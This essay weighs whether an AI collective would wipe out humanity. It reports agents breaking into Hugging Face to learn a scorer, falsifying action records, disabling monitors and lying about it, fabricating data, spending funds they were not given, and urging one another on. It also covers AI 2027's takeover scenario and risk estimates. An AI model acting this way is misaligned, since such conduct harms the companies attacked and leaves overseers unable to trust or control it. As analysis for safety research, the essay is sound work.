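Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had an impossible task, because the flaw they were supposed to use couldn't produce the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

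The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without using the flaws. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had found each flag. They broke into Hugging Face's servers mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks without the break-in.

Someone who knew only that the agents wanted to pass the test could not have predicted the attack. It also depended on a false belief about the scorer, just as the imaginary data-centre agent's decision depended on whether it thought anyone could trace sabotage.

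METR used AI agents to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
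| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The third row is the most relevant to instrumental convergence. About two-thirds of these agents sought access useful for many purposes without being told to. OpenAI similarly found that some agents turned from their own tasks to collecting information, login details and access for the group. This is a small-scale version of the pattern Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The agents' final goal was to pass a test, and none of the labels refers to hostility towards people.

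#### Whether they protected one another

The agents were surprisingly generous. They usually shared what they found even when it didn't help with their own tasks, and METR noticed no free-riding. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". Another agent, which had a very large computing budget left, hesitated to end its run early for the group. Others urged it to do so, and it eventually concluded that the sacrifice was rational.

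Many of these volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. Others were less willing, including one agent that planned a risky experiment but cancelled it minutes before submitting its work, having decided that the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit to the group.

Agents that valued their own survival above everything else would not have volunteered. Bostrom's suggestion that copies might care more about a shared goal than about any particular copy fits these cases better. The goal also outlasted individual agents. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and a much larger budget, which then organised hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents taken by METR, nine had at some point received work traceable to this organiser.

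#### Whether they behaved worse together

At least one agent did something in the group that it had been reluctant to do alone. It stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no authority to give it.

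METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly joined the attack. This figure covers only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, so it leaves out any that looked at the board and left. OpenAI describes some that left, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". Others stayed and objected. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another rejected the idea as manipulation. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

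In the earlier calculation about conspiracies, a single warning to humans could stop a plot. But the objections OpenAI quotes appeared in the agents' own reasoning or in messages to other agents. OpenAI learned of the activity from a security alert on July 19, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

It is harder to say whether the group made its members behave worse. The agents that found the board were often already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been more willing to break rules than the thousands that never found it. A fair comparison would randomly assign agents to two sets, give both sets the same tasks, and let only one set communicate.

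METR judged that the agents together achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. In the cases METR saw, their stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the group was far from acting as a single agent. Members ignored requests to pause, got in one another's way and sometimes came into open conflict.

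METR warns that the AI agents it used to analyse the transcripts were often unreliable. METR also didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents in the transcripts would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. Those two questions matter most for predicting whether AI agents would eliminate humanity.

### Over-persistence or power-seeking

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents on a page set up after the Hugging Face attack. Forlini reports that most occurred in May or June and that OpenAI often discovered or disclosed them months later. They vary a great deal:

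- An agent paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".
- A model that couldn't find earnings figures for a California county made them up.
- A model used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports about what it had found.
- Agents that were supposed to use only local files uploaded files to public websites so that others could read them.

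Most of these look like an agent cutting corners to finish a job. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, suspects that training taught OpenAI's agents to do this, because a scoring program still rewards cheating that it doesn't notice. OpenAI's investigation partly supports this. It found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the July attack, and that training reinforced the behaviour.

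We can't tell from the number 19 how common misbehaviour is. Forlini notes that OpenAI's reporting framework is voluntary, so the company can choose what to publish. The cases also come without a count of the tasks that agents completed without trouble. An increase in reports could mean that agents are behaving worse, that there are more of them, or that OpenAI is looking harder. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

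Later in October, OpenAI disclosed that during internal coding jobs, two agents had weakened systems meant to monitor them. One then denied doing so, as ABC News also reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two possible explanations. The agents may have followed their instructions too zealously, or they may tend to evade monitoring. OpenAI has not decided between the two.

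The details don't establish a motive. One agent was told not to send messages on a workplace chat app, and may have thought this also meant silencing alerts. The false denial looks more sinister, but an agent can also say something false about its work because it has lost track of what it did. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

In Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, an agent seeks power because it persists with its task. These arguments count against the common view that over-persistence is the harmless explanation and power-seeking the dangerous one. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi makes a similar point about an earlier disclosure. He argues that models that get around their restrictions to finish an assigned task are showing an early form of instrumental convergence, which he calls "the most classic alignment failure of all".

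A more useful question is whether an agent stops seeking access once its task no longer requires it. Developers could test this by telling an agent that its task is impossible and that it will receive full marks for saying so. An agent that was only too persistent in pursuing its task should then stop, while one that wanted access for its own sake, or for some longer-term goal, would have a reason to continue. A clever agent with such a motive might still stop for a while if it suspected a test.

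Some evidence from the July attack supports over-persistence as the explanation. The vast majority of agents on the board were working on tasks that no model had solved. The agent that organised much of the earlier cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found no connection to the software they had to break into, though its transcript ends soon afterwards. OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A fixed desire for power would probably not depend so much on instructions, unless the agents were hiding it.

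OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If agents misbehave because they are too persistent, this training should work fairly well. If they kept misbehaving even when stopping was easy and well rewarded, that would be much stronger evidence that they wanted something beyond their tasks.

### Amodei's warning about a swarm

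On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Franzen (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that Amodei had in mind a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. As Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*, Amodei warned that a swarm of this kind might be able to seize control of the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. It would do so through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control.

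This forecast is about what a swarm could do, so it bears on the fifth part of the claim about elimination, the collective's ability, and leaves the parts about motive open. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that experts doubt such a takeover is feasible. The period Amodei named runs from March to September 2027, so the forecast is still untested.

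The July attack suggests that a swarm might not need a grand motive to do something drastic. Hundreds of agents broke into a company to find out how a test would score them. If controlling more computers seemed useful for a similar reason, a stronger swarm might try to take them over without any long-term plan for the internet or humanity. People could die if hospitals and power grids lost their computers, but those deaths would be a side effect and would not amount to eliminating humanity.

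### From today's agents to a far more capable collective

Evidence from today's agents is most useful for testing sweeping statements, since a single clear case can refute one. For example, Heylighen argued that language models have no drives of their own and take their goals from whoever types the request. But the agents in July adopted goals from one another and pursued access that no user had asked for. This shows that a collective's working goals can move far from its users' requests, though not that the agents had drives like an animal's. Their behavior also counts against the claim that misaligned agents are bound to be hostile to humans, since they were badly misaligned and showed no sign of wanting to hurt anyone.

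It is much harder to show that something will never happen. Suppose researchers run 10,000 independent tests and no agent tries to kill anyone. Statisticians can work out how high the true rate, p, could be and still have a 5% chance of producing no cases:

(1 − p)<sup>10,000</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 10,000

The rate could therefore be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, about 300 out of a million agents in the same situation might try. To show that fewer than one in a million would do so, researchers would need about three million tests with no cases. Copies of one model may also share the same flaw, so we may learn less from thousands of tests on them than the formula implies.

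Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble the situation we want to predict, but no test can give today's agents a real chance of defeating humanity.

Greater ability could change the agents' behaviour in either direction. A more capable collective might have realised that OpenAI's scorer didn't check how agents found their flags, and left Hugging Face alone. It would also be less likely to get stuck on tasks of this difficulty. But people give more capable systems harder tasks, some of which will again be impossible, and a collective that got stuck would have far more powerful ways to look for help. The July attack would be a poor guide to its behaviour if it had learned in training to stop at that point, but might understate the danger if it had been rewarded for finding a way through.

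The agents in July were also unusually easy to study, because they wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating. CSIS notes that future models may learn to omit, shape or hide such reasoning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a "major warning shot" and fears it could be the last we get. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, asking what motives lay behind them and how training produced those motives. The answers would be more useful for forecasting than another count of incidents, because developers could use them to judge whether the next model's training is likely to produce the same motives.

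## Checking whether a doom or utopia scenario rests on analysis

No experiment can yet show what a superintelligent collective would do, so people often use stories to convey the danger or the promise. Some of these scenarios rest on months of research and others on little more than imagination, and readers can rarely tell which from the prose alone. They can check each step of a scenario by asking whether the writers based it on measurements, gave reasons for it, or assumed it.

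### How AI 2027 gets to elimination

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is probably the best-known doom scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with four co-writers, including Scott Alexander. It has two endings, and humanity dies in the one called "race".

In that ending, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its research. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, which work together like a company within the company. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins the trust of the US government and makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. The two countries replace both systems with Consensus-1, which they believe will keep the peace but which serves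 the aims of the two AIs. For a while people live well, with cures for most diseases and a generous income for everyone. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment", kills most of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

| Step | Basis | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds up until the end of 2026 | Measured, then extended | Trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores |
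| AI overtakes all humans during 2027 | Argued | Forecasting models, though the pace could be about five times faster or slower |
| Agent-4 does not share its makers' aims | Argued | Training often can't tell honest answers from ones that only look honest |
| Agent-4 wants knowledge and influence, and cares almost nothing for humans | Assumed | A best guess |
| The committee votes to carry on | Assumed | The other ending begins with the opposite vote |
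| Agent-5 gains trust instead of attacking | Argued | Humans could still switch it off, and waiting a few years loses it very little |
| The American and Chinese AIs make a deal | Argued | Neither wants to fight the other |
| The robot economy spreads until it needs human land | Argued | Rough comparisons with car factories, wartime industry and fast-growing plants |
| Killing everyone is Consensus-1's best response | Assumed | One sentence |

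The AI Futures Project says its forecast up to the end of 2026 is much better grounded than the rest, and it calls its account of Agent-4's psychology speculation. It also compares guessing Agent-4's strategy to guessing the moves of a far better chess player.

AI 2027's most original argument about motive is that the Agent-4 collective tries to survive and expand, even though individual copies don't mind being shut down because it happens to them all the time. It gives two reasons, which also apply to human organisations. Survival helps the collective get everything else it wants, and groups that neglect survival lose out to groups that don't. The first reason is instrumental convergence applied to a group agent. The second is weaker here because OpenBrain has only one Agent-4 collective, although teams within it could compete.

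The analysis in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is weakest where Consensus-1 kills humanity. By 2030 in the scenario, Consensus-1 controls the governments, the media and armies of drones. It has permission to build on human land, and most people wouldn't resist if it took more. People are hardly a threat to it, so its reason for killing them must be the space they take up. But it could presumably move everyone into a smaller area, and its robots are about to spread through the solar system. A footnote in the printed version mentions that it could leave the Earth alone and mine Mercury and the asteroids. None of the footnotes to this passage explains why it would prefer killing people to moving them.

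In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticized the same passage on different grounds. He argued that the biological attack would be far from certain to work, because by 2030 humans would have much better technology too. In the discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied that in this ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. People would therefore have no trustworthy AI to defend them. That reply may answer Buterin, but it concerns whether Consensus-1 could kill everyone and doesn't explain why it would.

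### How Amodei gets to utopia

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Amodei, describes what AI could do if everything went right. He wrote it two years before warning that a swarm might take over the internet. The AI in the essay is also a collective, made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Amodei calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In this scenario, it helps scientists make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology within five to ten years.

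| Step | Basis | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI this capable arrives | Assumed | Amodei sets the question aside |
| The AI does what people want | Assumed | He treats the alternative as a subject for discussions of risk |
| Major discoveries in biology come ten times faster | Argued | A few gifted researchers make many of them, often years later than they could have |
| Most cancer disappears | Measured, then extended | Death rates have fallen by about 2% a year |
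| People live to 150 | Weakly argued | Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century |
| Poor countries catch up quickly | Weakly argued | Some East Asian economies once grew by 10% a year |
| Democracy spreads | Weakly argued | It depends on democracies controlling the most powerful AI |

The argument about biology is the best part of the essay. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that scientists adapted from the immune system of bacteria. They had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it this way. If cleverness is often what's missing, a country of geniuses should help a great deal. He also lists things that cleverness can't hurry, such as cell growth and the length of clinical trials, which is why he expects a tenfold speed-up but doubts a hundredfold one.

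The forecasts based on trends need more care. If cancer deaths keep falling by 2% a year, the share left after n years is 0.98<sup>n</sup>, so deaths would fall by about 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. Amodei thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible, but at the present rate that would take about 148 years. The lifespan forecast goes further beyond its evidence. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 largely because fewer children died, which raises the average without making old people live longer. Amodei acknowledges this difference but still relies on the trend.

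He deals with the AI's motive in a single remark. An aligned AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people, he writes, and if the AI is unaligned, the discussion returns to risks. The AI in the essay is kind because he has defined it that way, so the essay is not evidence that a superintelligent collective would treat us well. Assuming the motive is a smaller fault here than it would be in *AI 2027*, because he says he is describing what happens if everything goes right, while the AI Futures Project says its goal is predictive accuracy.

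### Why a detailed story seems more likely

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a famous experiment about a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. For any two statements A and B:

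P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Training in forecasting doesn't seem to prevent the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The typical estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. Adding an invasion made the forecast less likely to come true, but it also gave the break a cause, and the forecasters rated it more than three times as likely.

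The account of humanity's last days in *AI 2027* affects readers in the same way. Most people told only that "an AI kills everyone in 2030" would want to know how. The dozen biological weapons, the chemical spray that triggers them and the drones that hunt down submarine crews make the event easier to picture, but each is also one more thing that has to happen. The AI Futures Project openly describes how its writers divided the work. Alexander rewrote the material in an engaging style, and the others say "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours".

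Just imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine watching Gerald Ford win and others to imagine watching Jimmy Carter win. Each group then gave the candidate it had imagined winning a better chance than the other group did. Spending an evening imagining a doom or utopia scenario can have the same effect.

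It is equally wrong to conclude that an outcome is unlikely because one detailed story about it is unlikely. Suppose there are 50 ways for AI to kill everyone, at most one of which can happen, and each has a probability of 0.2%. Any single story is then almost certainly false, but the chance of the outcome is 10%. The AI Futures Project describes *AI 2027* as only one of many possible futures. Showing that nobody would use a chemical spray therefore does little to show that AI won't kill everyone.

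Tversky and Kahneman found that people make the mistake much less often when they think about numbers of cases. We can do the same with a scenario by imagining 100 futures in which a system like Consensus-1 has taken control, and asking in how many it kills everyone, keeps people in reserves or ignores them. *AI 2027* describes one of these futures in detail, but we learn very little from it about the other 99.

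### What a good record proves

A scenario also becomes more convincing when its early predictions come true. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its forecasts with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, it had expected the best score on a well-known programming test to reach 85% by mid-2025, but the score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. The forecasters at FutureSearch, who had originally found the scenario far-fetched, called many of its specific predictions "scarily close" to reality a year later. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that by November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected an AI that could match an AI company's staff at research to arrive in 2027.

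The group's good record is a reason to take its forecasts of AI's abilities seriously. But the predictions it could grade were about test scores, revenue, computing power and how people use AI, not whether a superintelligent collective would kill anyone. The record therefore supports the first rows of the table but not the last.

*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the group put the real gap between the leading American companies at zero to two months. This slightly weakens the later part of the scenario, because each of several nearly equal collectives would have less chance of taking control alone. The scenario would still reach its ending if the rivals made a deal with one another, but more of them would have to agree.

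### The charge that doom is only a story

Pinker and Alexander argued about this in public in 2026. Pinker wrote an open letter in September, Alexander replied in October, and Pinker answered in November.

In his September letter, Pinker first argued that people who predict doom have a poor idea of what intelligence is. They treat it as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and ends in omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and doing experiments. If he is right, much of the fear comes from an intuition about what "smarter" means.

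Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that his case relies only on the ordinary meaning of "intelligent". GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in that sense, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will surpass us. He adds that the models that are best at translating also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in either. This suggests that their abilities rise together, as people's do.

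He then reviews Pinker's record, saying that Pinker has doubted since 2019, when GPT-2 was new, that AI would get much better. In 2022 the two men took part in a debate about whether larger models would stop making silly mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was also involved, wrote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker and several others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. Pinker guessed the mistakes would continue, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

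The record is a good reason to distrust Pinker's intuitions about what AI will be able to do, but a much weaker reason to doubt his argument that AI would have no urge to dominate. His point about observation also still holds, and Amodei makes it too when he argues that even a country of geniuses would have to wait for its experiments. But that point doesn't count against *AI 2027*, which states in a footnote that Agent-5 isn't omniscient.

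Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* by quoting the Consensus-1 passage alongside a cheerful Tom Lehrer song about everyone dying together in a nuclear war. He points out that 2027, which the writers had called the most likely year for human-level AI, was then about six weeks away. It is fair to criticize the passage, because it contains the least supported step in the scenario. But the date proves little, since a collective that arrived in 2032 would have the same reasons to kill us or leave us alone. Finding a forecast ridiculous is also an intuition, and it can be wrong. In 2019 most people would have laughed at the idea that AI agents would soon settle the Navier–Stokes question.

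Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the most detailed version of the charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They have an interest in the answer because they run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They complain that nearly every chapter of the book opens with a parable or is a story, and that one of its three parts is entirely about a fictional AI called Sable. The chapter on why AI would have the wrong aims has about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and 1,400 about an imaginary company. They say the chapter cites almost no research on real models.

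Barnett and colleagues also think the theory behind the stories can't be tested. Millions of people use AI every day, and hardly anyone catches it plotting to kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that we could doubt anyone's friendliness in the same way. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but without some sign of it we assume she is being kind.

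The comparison isn't quite fair. We know a great deal about why people bring cookies to work, and nobody has spent months rewarding the colleague for appearing generous. If her employer paid a bonus for every cookie, we would learn less about her character from them. Still, Barnett and colleagues have found a weakness in the theory. If bad behaviour by AI confirms it and good behaviour doesn't count against it, then we can't use today's models to decide whether it is true.

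Their own view has a similar problem. They expect a long period in which AI is too powerful to control completely but too weak to take over. Their example is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't conquer the world. They argue that people would notice and fix problems during that period, as they did with cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree that the fixes would work for a while and still expect them to fail once a system was strong enough to take over. Until then, both sides predict much the same thing. Researchers could learn more by checking whether a fix that works on one model, such as rewarding agents for admitting that a task is broken, keeps working on much more capable ones.

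### What scenarios are good for

A scenario can be defended as an illustration of an argument, not a replacement for it. The AI Futures Project published separate papers on how fast AI will improve and what goals it might have, and based its scenario on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played out the events as a game. The group says that filling in the whole picture raised questions they would otherwise have missed, much as armies learn from practising for an invasion that may never come. Amodei defends his essay similarly, arguing that a concrete vision advances discussion more than a vague and heavily qualified one.

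Scenarios can also work a little like experiments. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* presents a new version of events but keeps the original dates, because changing too much at once would have made it hard to see what caused the difference. The result is imagined, so it is only as good as the writers' judgement, but a reader can see which change led to which result.

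Taking out the drama can also hide how serious a warning is. Wennerberg complains that the group's November update and a researcher's comments on it obscure the danger of extinction with paragraphs of dry qualifications. A reader could easily finish both without realising that the writers feared everyone could die.

The defence works for any step that has an argument behind it. The account of Agent-5 gaining trust illustrates a good reason for a weak system to be patient. The killing in 2030 has no such argument behind it, so readers have to supply one. They could borrow Soares's point that an indifferent AI would use the Earth as well as the asteroids, but doing so assumes that Consensus-1 is indifferent.

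### Stories that sceptics tell

People who dismiss the danger also tell vivid stories. A popular one is that AI companies invented the apocalypse to sell their products. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball (2026) calls the apocalypse a story that the industry itself has imposed. The technology critic Paris Marx, cited by Wennerberg, calls it a "science fictional storyline" that makes the products look powerful and distracts from more ordinary harms.

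The idea that AI companies invented the fear of AI to sell their products calls for care because it is easy to picture executives planning it. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He adds that telling customers your product might kill them would be a very stupid way to sell it. His first two points are strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear, but they don't show that it is justified. Even if the companies had invented it to sell their products, it could still be justified.

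The less dramatic story, that people will fix the problems as they come up, as they did with planes, has the same appeal. It is familiar and easy to believe because it has happened so often, but that history is weak evidence about a technology that might one day resist being fixed.

### Four checks and their results

Anyone can test a scenario about AI with four questions. Would it be just as plausible with the opposite ending? Which step does its conclusion most depend on? What observation would count against it? Is the AI's motive based on facts about the AI or taken from human history?

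One way to test a scenario's ending is to replace it, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the new ending fits just as well. If it does, the earlier events don't support the original ending. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 could move people into reserves in mid-2030 and keep paying them their income instead of eliminating them. Nothing earlier in the story would have to change, except perhaps the guess about how little Consensus-1 cares about people. An ending in which humans easily regained control in 2030 would contradict several years of events. The scenario therefore supports a takeover much better than it supports elimination.

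*AI 2027* itself makes a larger swap in its "slowdown" ending, where the committee votes 6–4 the other way and cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts. Researchers then question the copies separately, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a reviewer from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, considers only the race ending realistic and thinks the slowdown needs "wildly optimistic miracles". If the reviewer is right, the vote affects the outcome less than the two endings suggest.

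Amodei's essay gives a similar result. His arguments support fast discoveries regardless of who ends up in charge, so his reasoning about biology is consistent with an ending in which the AI cures cancer and then seizes power. This is roughly what happens in *AI 2027*, where people enjoy something close to his utopia in 2029.

Readers can find which assumptions a scenario depends on by removing its steps one at a time. *AI 2027* could still end in disaster without the biological weapons, the stolen software or even China. But if Consensus-1 cared even slightly about human lives, it would have little reason to kill people it could easily move. Christiano estimated that sparing humanity would take perhaps a billionth of an AI's resources. Amodei could likewise drop any single cure from his scenario, but he needs the assumption that the AI does what people want. Both endings depend mainly on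 how much the writer decided the AI would care about us.

We could not tell from a few happy years which scenario we were in. But the AI Futures Project names one observation that would count against its scenario. It expects that by the time AI automates AI research, models will reason in a form that people can't read. If they still reason in mostly honest English, it says, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be more optimistic. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned in a form people could read, which is mildly encouraging. Amodei's forecast for biology is also testable, because it would fail if AI as capable as he describes had been at work for ten years and most diseases were still with us. No observation could count against his picture of the AI's motives, since he would regard a hostile AI as outside the essay's scope.

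*AI 2027* derives Agent-4's motives partly from its training. Agent-4 is rewarded for finishing research tasks, so it plausibly comes to want to do research, and knowledge and influence would help it do that. Its indifference to humans rests more on comparisons. *AI 2027* compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who finds regulations annoying, and its concern for people to most people's concern for insects. However, language models learn mostly from human writing, and people don't learn from insects in any similar way. Heylighen and Carlsmith both give reasons to think this difference matters, though it doesn't guarantee that an AI would care about people.

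Amodei assumes the AI's motive and then uses human history to argue that the future should turn out well. He argues that fairness and cooperation tend to win in the long run, and illustrates this with a novel by Iain M. Banks in which a man from a peaceful society beats a brutal emperor at the empire's own game. But both this history and the evidence that trade prevents conflict come from people who needed one another, and a superintelligent collective might not need us.

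## Putting a probability on the claim

Many people who work on AI have a personal estimate of the chance that it causes a catastrophe for humanity, which they call p(doom). Such an estimate has to account for all possible futures, not just one scenario. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists guesses as high as Yampolskiy's 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The estimates vary partly because people disagree about AI, and partly because they estimate different outcomes over different periods and use different methods.

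### Multiplying the steps to disaster

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the danger down into six premises about the period up to 2070. He assigned each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable price, AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
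| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

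In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%.

The total is very sensitive to the inputs. Giving every premise 90% produces 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53%. When Carlsmith tried the lowest and highest figures he found reasonable, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%.

The first two premises are much less doubtful now than in 2021, since companies already run teams of agents that plan their own work and solve famous problems in mathematics. Setting both to 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives an overall probability of about 10%. A reader who accepts Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence will want to lower the probabilities of the third and fourth premises.

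Carlsmith's total covers more than elimination, because his last two premises would also be true if AI systems took permanent control and ruined humanity's prospects without killing anyone.

### Multiplying the failures of every escape

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They consider four ways:

1. Scientists never work out how to build extremely powerful AI.
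2. Humanity bans it.
3. Extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
4. People reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy us.

Humanity is lost only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the previous ones have failed, the risk is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets a risk of about 66%, and an optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%. A ninefold difference in the chance assigned to each step therefore produces a 6,561-fold difference in the final risk.

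Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5%, because a lower estimate requires being very confident about something. Someone who gives an 80% chance that extremely powerful AI never arrives must still be more than 75% sure that the third or fourth way would work to keep the risk under 5%, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Someone who gives that only a 20% chance must be about 94% sure.

Their estimate covers a few thousand years, so even a small yearly risk adds up. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over ten years but 63% over a thousand. They also count it as a failure to survive if the population falls drastically and stays low, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives.

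### How each method can mislead

A woman wants to estimate her chance of catching a flight. She lists ten things that have to go right, such as the alarm, the taxi and the security queue, and gives each a 95% chance. Multiplying them gives 60%, although she has caught her last fifty flights. She was reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so each step she added lowered the result. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. It is roughly the reverse of the mistake people made about Linda the bank teller, where an extra detail made a story seem more likely.

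Carlsmith discusses this problem and a related one, that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises coming true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, we would have learned that humanity was bad at controlling them and should expect worse to follow. He checked his result by reducing the argument to three premises and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. Using fewer premises can also hide how many things have to happen.

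The survival method tends to overestimate the risk, because each escape left off the list would have lowered it. Adding a fifth escape with a 50% chance of working would halve the risk from 6.25% to about 3%. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung, 2025) suggests one such escape, in which there are many superhuman AI systems and the well-behaved ones restrain the rest. Dung concludes that the survival method gives an upper bound and Carlsmith's method a lower bound, since disaster could also come by a route that Carlsmith's premises leave out, and recommends using both.

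In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept the fifth escape but doubt that they have missed much else. They compare their method to guessing whether a friend will come to your party. You consider illness, a better party and a babysitter who cancels, and if the friend stays away, it will probably be for one of those reasons. But we can list those reasons because we have seen many people miss parties, and nobody has experience of surviving superintelligence.

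Neither bound holds if the inputs are wrong. The 5% and 6.25% figures are close mostly by coincidence, because the first covers the years to 2070, while the second covers thousands of years and uses 50% only as an example.

### What the published estimates are about

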